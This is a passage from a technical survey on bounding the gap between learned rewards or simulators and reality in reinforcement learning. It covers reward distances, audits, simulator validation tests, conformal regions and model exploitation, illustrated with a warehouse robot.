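The effect of a reward error depends heavily on the penalty strength β. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores 0.01% of the reference model's responses 1 point higher than the rest, which all get the same score. With β = 1, the overrated responses rise to only 0.027% of the output. With β = 0.1, their weight grows by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and they make up 69% of the output. If learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model, so e^(1/β) can serve as the coverage ratio when a task consists of a single response.

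### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Another approach compares the learned reward with the true one directly, without running a policy. Subtracting one from the other is misleading. Skalse and colleagues note that doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but can change the reward values by an arbitrarily large amount. A very small reward and its negative are numerically close, yet they rank policies in opposite orders.

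Observing a policy trained on the learned reward can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but puts C above B. The policy correctly goes to A until a change in the environment makes A unreachable, and then it goes to C instead of B.

A useful distance ignores differences that cannot change the ranking of policies, such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Another such difference is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Engineers use it to give hints, such as credit for approaching the packing station. Over an episode, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which does not depend on the policy. The ranking also stays the same if a penalty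 of 1 for each collision is replaced by a penalty of 0.01 for every move with a 1% chance of collision. Skalse and colleagues call this *S′-redistribution*.

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to remove scaling and shaping. To each reward R(s, a, s′), EPIC adds the average of

γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′),

where the action A and the states S and S′ are drawn independently from chosen distributions. Any potential Φ cancels out. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), a number between 0 and 1.

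STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also removes redistribution. One version takes any fixed policy, computes its value V(s) under the reward in question, and replaces the reward by

the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′),

where S′ now follows the environment's real transitions. It divides the result by its length, so that scale drops out, and measures how far apart the two standardised rewards are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes half the ordinary straight-line distance, which also gives a number between 0 and 1.

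For example, suppose the robot always starts from the same packing station, chooses one of three routes and returns. The true rewards for the wide aisle, narrow aisle and loading bay are (2, 1, 0). The learned reward swaps the last two, giving (2, 0, 1). With only one state and a policy that picks routes at random, the adjustment subtracts the mean, leaving (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0). Both have length √2, and dividing by it gives (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). These are 1 apart, and the STARC distance is half that, 0.5.

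| Learned reward | Plain distance from (2, 1, 0) | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| (25, 15, 5), same order | 27.4 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 1), last two swapped | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 2), order reversed | 2.8 | 1 |

With this formula, two perpendicular rewards are about 0.71 apart, so a distance of 0.5 still indicates some agreement. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), however, describes 0.5 as the distance between unrelated rewards.

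Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance d limits regret. If the learned reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then the true return satisfies

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (the range of J over all policies) × d,

for some constant U that depends on the environment and the version of STARC. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so a small distance is necessary as well as sufficient for low worst-case regret. Both proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and they establish that the constants exist without giving their values. The tiny example shows that U can exceed 1. The learned reward (2, 0, 1) rates the loading bay equal to an even mix of the two aisles, but the true reward per trip is 0 for the loading bay and 1.5 for the mix. That is 75% of the range at a distance of 0.5, so U is at least 1.5.

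Suppose a warehouse operator has an old controller with a known real cost of 3, and a new policy does at least as well under the learned cost. The new policy's real cost is then at most 3 + 100 × U × d. Even if U were only 1.5, the distance d would have to be about 0.013 or less to guarantee that the real cost stays within the limit of 5. Without a trusted policy to compare against, STARC gives no limit on the real cost, because it ignores scale by design. If the learned cost is always half the true cost, the distance is 0, but a policy with a real cost of 8 has a learned cost of 4.

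EPIC also has a regret bound, but a weaker one. Gleave and colleagues prove that training on the wrong reward loses at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ) in return, where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the length of the true reward written as a list of numbers, and K depends on how well the chosen transitions cover those of the policies optimal for the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues object that ‖R‖ can be huge even when all policies have nearly the same return, so a loss that is small relative to ‖R‖ may still be most of the range of returns. They prove that EPIC has no regret bound relative to that range.

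EPIC can give a distance close to 0 for two rewards that disagree about everything a robot can really do. It draws its states independently, so it includes impossible transitions such as passing through walls. If both rewards give enormous credit for those transitions, that agreement can outweigh their disagreement about the possible ones. Gleave and colleagues include impossible transitions on purpose, since a move that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that this evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. STARC avoids the problem by using the transitions of a particular environment, which for a safety claim should be the real one.

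On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found that EPIC distance had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, and the comparable STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856. Estimates in larger environments are much rougher. On a simulated robot arm, the sampled distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is 0. The sampled distance between the reward and its negation was 1.71, and the true distance is 2. The sampled distances still ranked the rewards correctly, but a regret bound depends on the size of the distance, and these errors were far too large for that use.

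### When further training does harm

A developer who knows the distance between the training reward and the true one can also use it to decide when to stop training. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained policies in small grids, trees and random environments on mixtures of the true reward and another reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return first rose and then fell as the training reward was optimised harder. The rewards were random, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the same thing happens in real projects, but it shows that training past a certain point can lower the true return.

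The explanation is geometric. Training changes how often the policy visits each state, moving in the direction that raises the learned return fastest. At first, that direction also tends to raise the true return. Eventually the policy reaches a limit on what is possible, as when a robot already drives the shortest route, and training has to turn and follow that limit. The new direction may raise the learned return slightly while lowering the true return.

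Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for stopping training when the angle between the two rewards, after removing differences that do not affect the ranking, is at most θ. The rule stops training once the learned return, per unit of change in the visits, rises at less than sin θ times its fastest possible rate. Beyond that point, the return would fall under some possible true reward within the angle θ. For θ = 10°, the threshold is about 17% of the fastest rate. The rule prevented the decline in all their experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of environment. It also offers no protection if the real angle is larger than θ.

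### Auditing the reward where the policy goes

For a safety limit, the most direct evidence is an audit of the learned cost on states that the trained policy visits. The engineers sample these states with the right discounting by running the policy and ending each episode with probability 1 − γ (here 1%) at every step. They keep the last state of each episode, and an auditor decides whether there was contact, using a more reliable source than the detector, such as a close inspection of the scene. Only missed contacts count against the safety claim. Keeping one state per episode makes the samples independent, whereas a hundred consecutive frames of the same contact would add little evidence beyond the first.

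If the auditor finds no missed contacts in 299 samples, the rate of missed contacts is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a 1% rate would produce this result less than 5% of the time. The reward gap is then at most 1. One missed contact raises the required number of samples to 473. If the reward gap may take up only half the margin, the audit needs 598 samples with no missed contacts.

Drawing 299 samples from the old test images would probably have missed the film-wrapped pallets. They appear in 0.01% of those images, so the chance of drawing none is 97%. If the samples came instead from states visited by the policy that relies on these pallets, half would show the problem.

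When the transitions are also imperfect, the engineers can still audit simulated states. As in the previous section, they can write the gap as an average over simulated visits, but they must average the transition error over simulated visits too.

An audit covers one policy, so it has to be repeated as training changes the policy. A developer who audits ten versions and releases one that passed has ten chances of a lucky result. Allowing each audit an error probability of 0.5% keeps the total at 5% and raises the required clean sample to 528. If the engineers add the mistakes they find to the detector's training data, the next audit needs new states. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends monitoring examples with extreme rewards during training. This is a good way to find errors, but not to estimate how common they are, because the examples are not a random sample.

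Research on language models supports checking the reward against the current policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports reward-model accuracy separately for responses from the initial policy and for an existing dataset. Even accuracy measured on the initial policy's responses can go out of date once training changes the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses this by retraining the reward model after every few policy updates, with more weight on labelled responses that the current policy is likely to give. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but reweighting cannot help with kinds of response that are missing from the labelled data. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model to the newest policy's responses during training, and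 reports faster training and better true reward on a task of choosing when to comply and when to refuse. Both methods reduce the error, but a safety claim still needs an audit to bound the remaining error.

Many language-model agents learn from a *verifier*, a program that checks an answer, for example by running tests on code. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, regardless of the kind of answer. A policy that is right with probability p then passes with probability 0.1 + 0.7p. Pass rates therefore rank policies correctly, and a developer who knows both error rates can recover p. A verifier that always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer is dangerous because a policy can learn to give that kind of answer every time.

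*Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that developers who fix such loopholes one at a time will probably leave the hardest ones to notice. It also distinguishes a reward model's failure to generalise from errors in the human judgments it learned from. An audit by the same kind of judge can reveal only the failure to generalise. If the people who labelled the warehouse images could not see contact through clear film, auditors looking at similar images will agree with the detector. A pressure sensor on the robot's bumper would record the contact.

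## Measuring a model's accuracy with real data

The bounds so far assume the simulator's error is known. The warehouse engineers can estimate it from a log of real moves. Each entry records a state s, an action a and the state s′ that followed, so they can give the simulator s and a and compare its prediction with s′.

The log covers an older controller's visits, so the engineers still need the coverage ratio C to apply its results to a new policy. It also contains only one real outcome for each state and action, because a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, but the bounds concern the whole distribution of outcomes.

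### Predicting one step ahead

The simplest test uses *held-out* moves, which the engineers did not use to build or tune the model. They measure the distance between each predicted next state and the real one, then average these distances. If the model predicts a single next state, this average is an unbiased estimate of w, the average Wasserstein distance in the bound γ/(1 − γ) × L × w. If the model samples its prediction from a distribution, the average overstates w. Even a perfect model would show some error, because two runs of the same random process rarely agree exactly.

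The estimate also has sampling error. Suppose predictions are never more than 10 cm off and the held-out moves are independent. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an average of bounded numbers is far from its expected value. After 10,000 moves, it implies with 95% confidence that w is at most the measured average plus 1.2 mm. In the earlier example with L = 10 per metre, 1 mm of error used up the whole margin. Reducing the 1.2 mm allowance to 0.1 mm takes 1.5 million moves, or fewer with a bound that accounts for how rare large errors are.

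Without a finite Lipschitz constant L, the bound needs the total variation distance. To test whether this distance is large, the engineers can train a classifier to tell real moves (s, a, s′) from simulated ones with the same s and a. If real and simulated moves are equally common and the classifier labels 55% of new cases correctly, the average total variation distance over the log is at least 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. Accuracy no better than chance doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better classifier might still tell the moves apart.

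*Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) proves that, for continuous quantities such as position, there is no useful upper bound on total variation distance without assumptions about the distributions. Any method whose 95% upper bound is valid for all distributions must return 1, the largest possible value, at least 95% of the time, even if the two distributions are identical and the samples are huge. Two finite samples of a continuous quantity never share a point, so they are always consistent with distributions that do not overlap at all.

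Hore and Barber add the same kind of random jitter to both samples before comparing them, which makes upper bounds possible, but with enough jitter any two distributions look alike. To use such a bound for the reward gap, we again need a Lipschitz constant L. If the jitter moves a point by h on average, it adds at most 2 × L × h to the possible difference in continuation cost at each step.

*The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (2019) points out that it is possible to choose a model whose total variation distance from the true distribution is close to the smallest among the candidates, even when that distance can't be estimated from a finite sample.

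### From likelihood to total variation

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describes how the theory gets around this difficulty. Developers fit the model by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the model that minimises the average of −log P̂(s′ | s, a) over the recorded moves. With unlimited data, this average equals

(the entropy of the real outcomes) + KL(P ‖ P̂).

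The entropy is the randomness that no model can predict away. The KL divergence is the extra loss from using P̂ in place of the true distribution P. *Pinsker's inequality* then gives

total variation distance ≤ √(KL/2),

and the same holds between the average distance and the average KL divergence.

For example, suppose the real robot's stopping points follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the simulator has the same curve shifted by 1 mm. The KL divergence is 0.1²/2 = 0.005, so Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by 0.05. The true distance is 0.04, so the bound is close here. The bound's dependence on the square root of the KL divergence is more of a problem, because making the bound 100 times smaller requires a KL divergence 10,000 times smaller.

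*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) gives a standard result that relates the accuracy of a model chosen from a finite number of candidates to the amount of data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's average squared distance is at most 2 × ln(number of candidates/δ)/(number of moves). The table applies this to a million candidates with 95% confidence, for a robot that makes fifty moves a second.

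| Average KL divergence | Bound on total variation | Bound on cost gap | Moves needed | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 990 | 3,400 | 1 minute |
| 0.0002 | 0.01 | 99 | 340,000 | 2 hours |
| 0.000002 | 0.001 | 9.9 | 34 million | 8 days |
| 0.00000002 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 3.4 billion | 2 years |

The result assumes that the moves are independent and that the true dynamics are among the candidates. The second assumption is unlikely to hold exactly for any simulator of a real warehouse.

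The engineers cannot avoid that assumption by calculating the KL divergence from the held-out loss, because the loss also includes the environment's entropy, which they do not know. A loss of 1.3 could come from a perfect model of a very random environment or a poor model of a predictable one. The entropy cancels when they compare two models on the same data, so the loss can show which model is better, but not whether either is good enough. Jiang explains that even this comparison fails when the model learns its own compressed version of the state. The entropy then depends on the compression, and training can lower the loss by discarding information that is hard to predict.

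Models that predict a single next state fail for a different reason. They give every other state probability 0, so the KL divergence is infinite if the real next state ever differs from the prediction. Jiang notes that very few works in deep reinforcement learning fit a stochastic model by likelihood. Most minimise the distance between predicted and real states, which does not make the total variation distance small. He cites a 2017 finding by Talvitie that models trained on raw pixels easily generate images that the real system could never produce. Minimising distance is still justified if the continuation cost is Lipschitz, or if the noise is Gaussian with known variance, because minimising squared distance then gives the same model as maximising likelihood.

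Rare events can also make the KL divergence infinite if the simulator never produces them. Suppose a person steps out from behind a shelf once in 100,000 moves and the simulator contains no people. The KL divergence from the real environment to the simulator is then infinite, even though the missing event adds only about 0.00001 to the total variation distance.

### Predicting several steps ahead

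In an *open-loop rollout*, engineers start the simulator in a recorded state, feed it the recorded actions, and let it run on its own predictions. They then plot its distance from the recorded path against the number of steps. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) addresses the growth of errors in such rollouts with a model that directly predicts the result of a whole sequence of actions.

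Rollouts can reveal errors that a one-step average misses. If the simulator is off by 1 mm at every step, its one-step average error is 1 mm, whatever direction the errors point in. After 100 steps, it is off by 10 cm if the errors all point in the same direction and add up, but by only about 1 cm if they point in random directions and mostly cancel.

The plot helps to estimate κ, the factor by which small differences grow in one step. κ determines L in the gap bound. The estimate is rough because L depends on the fastest growth anywhere, and the log covers only some paths. The recorded actions also stay the same wherever the simulated robot is, whereas a real policy would steer it back towards the middle of the aisle.

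Some developers compare only the predicted and recorded rewards along the rollout, a measure called the MuZero loss after a game-playing program. Jiang shows that this can favour a wrong model, however much data there is. In a warehouse version of his example, a pallet blocks either the left or the right aisle with equal probability. The robot sees which aisle is blocked before choosing, and it gets a reward of −1 for entering the blocked aisle and 0 for entering the other. The old controller chose at random. A correct simulator also places its pallet at random, so its predicted reward differs from the recorded reward half the time, and the average squared error is 1/2. A wrong simulator has no pallets and gives a reward of −1/2 for either aisle. Its squared error is always 1/4, so it scores better than the correct simulator, even though it predicts a reward of −1/2 for a policy that always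 enters the blocked aisle, when the real reward is −1.

Averaging many simulated runs before comparing does not solve this. The correct simulator's average prediction is then also 1/2, and the two models tie.

In Jiang's second example, the environment and models are deterministic, but the test may still need an enormous amount of data. The robot makes H choices between left and right. The wrong model predicts a reward of 100 for going right every time, when the true reward is 0. The wrong and true models predict the same rewards for all other sequences. If H is 20 and the old controller chose at random, the robot goes right every time in about one in a million episodes. A one-step test of predicted states would detect the wrong model the first time the robot went right.

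### Why failing to find a difference proves little

A *two-sample test* compares a set of real outcomes with a set of simulated ones and produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same distribution. A low p-value is evidence that the simulator is wrong, but a high one does not bound any term in the reward gap.

Suppose the real robot touches a shelf on 1% of its trips around a corner and the simulated robot never does. Fifty real trips have a 61% chance of including no contact, in which case the real and simulated results look identical. An engineer who wants the simulator to pass validation can raise that chance by collecting less data.

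An *equivalence test* assumes that the difference exceeds a stated tolerance, rather than that there is no difference, and accepts the simulator only if the data refute that assumption. In the usual version, two one-sided tests at the 5% level, the simulator passes when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the tolerance.

Suppose the tolerance for the mean stopping distance is 5 mm, and the real robot stops 2 mm later than the simulated one on average, with a standard deviation of 10 mm. After 10 stops, the interval runs from −3.8 to 7.8 mm. The difference is not significant in an ordinary test, but the equivalence test does not pass either, because there are too few data to conclude anything. If the mean and standard deviation are the same after 100 stops, the interval runs from 0.3 to 3.7 mm. The difference is now significant, but the equivalence test passes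 because the whole interval is within the tolerance. If stopping late is the only danger, only the upper end of the interval matters for a safety claim.

*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) applies this method to factory simulations written by language-model agents. Each simulation is compared with a reference simulation that the researchers wrote, using 100 runs of each. Throughput and utilisation must agree to within 5%, and queue contents and waiting times to within 15%. Passing this test doesn't show that a simulation matches a real factory.

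Adding a tolerance to a test does not by itself shift the burden of proof onto the claim that the model is valid. *p-Value as the Strength of Evidence Measured by Confidence Distribution* (2020) treats simulation validation as a test whose null hypothesis is that the model is valid within an acceptable range. An ordinary test would fail to reject that hypothesis whenever data were scarce, although the paper's own p-value is meant to measure support for it directly. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) shows that tests of this kind can be converted into equivalence tests, but in practice they need recalibrating.

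*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), which concerns simulated survey respondents, recommends deriving the tolerance from the intended use and fixing it in advance. For the warehouse robot, the tolerance follows from the exact equation for the cost gap. For each real move, the engineers compute the continuation cost V̂(s′) of the real next state and subtract the average V̂ over the simulator's predictions. The cost gap is 99 times the average of these differences over the policy's real visits, so it is at most 1 if that average is at most 1/99, or about 0.0101.

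If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 and their measured average is 0, about 6,600 independent moves are enough to establish this with 95% confidence. With a standard deviation of 5, it takes about 660,000. Both are far below the 3.4 billion in the table because this test involves only a single average, while total variation involves every possible event. But the moves must come from the policy under test, weighted by the discount.

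A simulator can also have a low average error and still be badly wrong somewhere. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) proves that, without structural assumptions, no equivalence test can confirm that a difference stays within given limits at every point. Data can still refute such a claim, but supporting it requires an assumption about how the error varies between the points tested.

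### A bound at every state and action

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) make such an assumption in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*. They compare a simple mathematical model, which predicts one next state, with a detailed simulator whose outcomes are partly random. In our notation, f̂ᵢ(s, a) is the model's prediction for coordinate i of the next state, and fᵢ(s, a) is the simulator's random outcome. The *simulation-gap function* gᵢ has to satisfy

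|E[fᵢ(s, a)] − f̂ᵢ(s, a)| ≤ gᵢ(s, a)

for every state and action. The method builds it from a finite sample.

1. **Cover the state space.** Choose N states so that every possible state lies within a distance ρ of one of them. The number of actions, M, must be finite.
2. **Run the simulator.** For each of the N × M pairs, run one step m times and take the average next state, f̄ᵢ.
3. **Solve a scenario program**, an optimisation problem that imposes a condition only at the sampled points. Write the gap function as a weighted sum of chosen basis functions, qᵢ·b(s, a), and find the weights qᵢ that give the smallest maximum η, subject to |f̄ᵢ − f̂ᵢ| + δ₁ ≤ qᵢ·b(s, a) ≤ η at every sampled pair.
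4. **Allow for sampling error.** If the variance of fᵢ is at most v, Chebyshev's inequality says that f̄ᵢ misses the true mean by more than δ₁ with probability at most β₁ = v/(δ₁²m). A second allowance, δ₂, covers the estimated change between neighbouring states and fails with probability at most β₂ = 2v/(δ₂²m).
5. **Fill in the space between samples.** Assume that the model, the simulator's average and the fitted function are Lipschitz, with constants L₁, L₂ and L₃. Moving from a sampled state to one within ρ can then change the comparison by at most (L₁ + L₂ + L₃)ρ.

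The final function is

gᵢ(s, a) = qᵢ·b(s, a) + (L₁ + L₂ + L₃)ρ + δ₂,

with a stated probability of at least 1 − β₁ − β₂. For all coordinates together, the failure probabilities add up. A controller designed to withstand any disturbance up to gᵢ should then work in the simulator, at least on average.

The first study used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator. An earlier version of the method, presented in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024), assumed that the simulator was deterministic. When Sangeerth and colleagues ran the earlier controller 1,000 times from one starting point, 44 runs ended in a collision. With the new gap function, none of 1,000 runs did, so the collision rate from that starting point is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The second study used a pendulum in the PyBullet simulator. The earlier controller let the pendulum leave its safe range, while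 the new one kept the average of 1,000 trajectories inside it. The stated guarantees are 95.95% for the TurtleBot and 93.8% for the pendulum.

The collision results are encouraging, but the guarantees are weaker than they look. The Chebyshev step covers one state-action pair at a time, while the scenario program relies on all the sampled averages at once, so the probability applies to a pair chosen in advance, not to the whole state space simultaneously. The printed TurtleBot numbers also do not fit the formulas. With v = 0.007, δ₁ = 0.01 and m = 1,000, β₁ is 0.07 rather than the printed 0.0028, which lowers the overall guarantee to about 57%. The gap function for position is about 0.112 per step, but the robot moves at most 0.01 per step. No controller could hold its course against a worst-case push of that size at every step, so the published figures do not explain the controller's success.

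The number of samples grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. By area, covering the pendulum's two-dimensional state space at the stated radius takes at least 8,000 states. Covering the TurtleBot's three-dimensional space takes at least 4.9 million. With 441 actions and 1,000 repeats, the TurtleBot needs over two trillion simulated steps, or nearly 70 million a second for the reported 8.7 hours of data collection. Halving ρ multiplies the number of states by 2 for each dimension. With 100 sample points along each dimension, three dimensions need a million states, and the twelve dimensions of a six-joint arm (six angles and six speeds) need 10²⁴.

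*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, but it also samples a cover of the state space. All three papers compare a mathematical model with a simulator rather than a real robot. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements on real systems to future work. A warehouse robot, unlike a simulator, cannot restart from exactly the same state a thousand times.

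If both systems were deterministic, a gap function would limit the prediction error at every state, and the engineers would not need a coverage ratio. If either system is random, the function limits only the error in the mean. For example, a robot that swerves 10 cm left or right with equal probability matches, on average, a model that drives straight ahead.

### Checking that real paths stay inside predicted sets

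*Reachset conformance* avoids the problem with averages by checking each real measurement individually. For a given starting state and sequence of commands, engineers compute the set of outputs the model could produce at each time, allowing for bounded disturbances. The model passes if every real measurement lies in the set for its time. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) defines the test for physical robots, and *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) extends it to tasks where a robot touches objects and its dynamics change on contact.

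If the sets contain everything the real robot can do and none of them touches a shelf, the robot cannot touch a shelf. But Lützow and Althoff (2024) note in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* that finitely many measurements can only check conformance for those samples, not prove it in general.

In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) keep the model's equations and find the smallest disturbance sets that account for all the recorded paths. If they adjust d size parameters to fit n independent paths, the model covers a new path with an expected probability of at least 1 − d/(n + 1). A second formula gives the confidence that a model fitted to a particular data set reaches a given coverage. For a simulated pendulum with d = 5, 500 paths establish 95% coverage with confidence above 99.9999%, and about 1,160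 paths establish 98% coverage.

They also tested the method on recordings of an industrial robot arm, the KUKA KR300. Models fitted to 200 half-second windows covered about 98% of new windows, compared with a guaranteed average of about 97%. All the windows came from the same 34 recorded movements, so the guarantee applies to similar windows but not to new movements. Lützow and colleagues state that it also no longer holds if operating conditions change.

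For a collision limit, coverage of whole episodes would bound the cost without adding up one-step errors. Suppose 97% of the policy's real episodes stay inside sets that touch no obstacles. The other 3% have a cost return of at most 100 each, so the expected cost return is at most 3. Keeping the sets small enough over a long episode is difficult. For some of the KUKA models, the estimated error grew without limit even over half a second, because friction changes abruptly near zero speed.

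### Calibrated regions around a prediction

Many learned models predict their own uncertainty. A *calibration* test counts how many real outcomes fall inside the predicted regions; a 90% region should contain 90% of them. Good calibration does not by itself bound the reward gap. For example, a model could predict the same region, covering most of the warehouse, whatever the robot is commanded to do. It can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for predicting collisions.

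*Conformal prediction* draws a region around each prediction that contains the real outcome with at least a chosen probability, even if the model is wrong. The engineers compute the prediction error on n held-out moves and sort the errors from smallest to largest. To allow a failure probability α, they take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and use it as the radius of the region around each new prediction. With 999 moves and α = 0.01, the radius is the 990th smallest error, and the next real outcome falls inside the region with probability at least 99%.

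The regions also limit w. If the radius is 1 mm, α is 0.01 and no error exceeds 10 cm, the average error is at most 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2 mm. For an α of 0.0001, the rate that the simulation lemma required, the engineers need at least 9,999 moves. With exactly that many, the radius is the largest error they saw.

The model's uncertainty can still shape the region. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) uses a world model's predicted uncertainty to stretch the region in some directions and held-out errors to set its size, without assuming the predicted uncertainty is calibrated. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) similarly corrects predicted Gaussian distributions, using camera images to adapt the correction to the surroundings.

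The guarantee assumes that the held-out cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Consecutive moves by one robot usually are not exchangeable. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) warns that the assumption is especially restrictive when only one time series is available.

One solution is to treat each whole run as a single case, so that the errors within a run can depend on each other in any way. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) does this for errors in estimating the state, and *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) does it for errors in a learned model. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) instead starts with a separate region for each step, though it also describes a more efficient alternative. If the total failure probability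 is 5% over 100 steps, each step is allowed 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 runs. Scoring each run by its largest error requires at least 19 runs, although the region would usually be very wide with so few.

The 5% is also an average over all the situations in the data. The old controller spent 0.1% of its time in narrow aisles, so regions that contain 99% of its moves overall could miss every move in those aisles. *Pixels to Proofs* therefore adds a second conformal test to identify states that resemble the calibration data, and its planner relies on the model only in those states.

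Adaptive versions of the method adjust the radius as new errors come in. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses one because exchangeability easily fails in time series. These adjustments help once a robot is running, but the operator needs evidence before deployment. That evidence has to come from runs with the same policy and conditions as deployment, because a retrained robot's runs are not exchangeable with its old ones.

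## Why optimising a policy in a model makes the model less reliable

Suppose the warehouse simulator passes every test on the old controller's log, and the engineers then train a new policy in it. Training changes the policy in any way that raises its simulated score. Shorter routes raise the score, but so do routes on which the simulator misses collisions. *Model exploitation* is the simulated return that a policy gains from the model's errors and loses in the real environment. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls it a central concern for policies that learn from simulated experience.

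### Training seeks out favourable errors

As with a learned cost, training steers the policy towards states where the model's errors favour it, so even errors that average to zero over the whole warehouse will not average to zero over the states the trained policy visits. The errors can be large in states that the old controller avoided, because the simulator learned from a log with few examples of those states.

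*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car must stay out of a rectangular zone. The world model learned from images that never showed the car inside the zone. When an imagined drive entered the zone, the predicted images moved the car instantly to a safe place outside it. A policy trained in this model could learn to drive straight through the zone. Video models of robots can make a similar error by predicting success for actions that fail in reality. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tries to correct this error.

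Some training methods use the model only to generate experience, while others use its internal equations to calculate how a small change in each action would change the predicted return. *World Models* notes that the second approach can be highly efficient but makes training more vulnerable to model errors.

### Choosing the best of many simulated scores

Exploitation can also occur without any training in the model. Suppose the engineers have 100 policies that all have a real cost return of 16.5. The simulator is right on average, but its errors for the policies are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. On average, the lowest of the 100 simulated costs will be about 4, which is about 12.5 below the real cost. The policy with that simulated cost appears to the operator to meet the limit of 5, although its real cost is more than three times the limit.

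Running more simulated episodes does not reduce the bias, because the model's errors are the same in every episode. The bias grows with the number of candidate policies, from 7.7 for ten to 16.2 for a thousand. It shrinks if the policies really differ in quality, because part of the winner's lead is then real. If the real costs also vary with a standard deviation of 5, the bias is about 8.9.

Errors shared by all the policies cancel in the comparison, so they add no selection bias. Training compares far more than 100 versions of a policy, but successive versions behave alike and share most of their errors, so the number of versions cannot simply replace the 100 in this calculation.

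### Checking the model again after training

The engineers therefore have to check the model again under the trained policy, even if it passed every test before training. They need real data that they did not use to fit the model, train the policy or choose among policies. Importance-sampling tests can sometimes use data collected under another policy, by giving more weight to actions that the trained policy would choose more often than that policy did.

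Some developers correct the model during training. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits. The survey describes World-VLA-Loop, which feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into the world model. This reduces the policy's exploitation of model errors, but the next test needs fresh episodes, as with the audits of a learned cost.

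*Rollback* (2026) updated a world model along with the policy, then tested it on eight real episodes in which a robot had failed to extract a block. It replayed each episode's recorded actions five times in the world model, and the reward model correctly reported no success in any of the 40 replays. The episodes came from the policy itself, so they covered states it visits, but *Rollback* had also used them to adapt the world model. Even with fresh episodes, no false success in eight would show with 95% confidence only that the false-success rate is below about 31%.

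### Charging the policy for uncertainty

*Pessimism* reduces exploitation by making uncertain states expensive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u measures the model's uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. With costs, the penalty is positive. Suppose u(s, a) is never smaller than the total variation distance between the real and predicted next states. The simulation lemma, averaged over simulated visits, then suggests the cost

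c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ/(1 − γ) × u(s, a).

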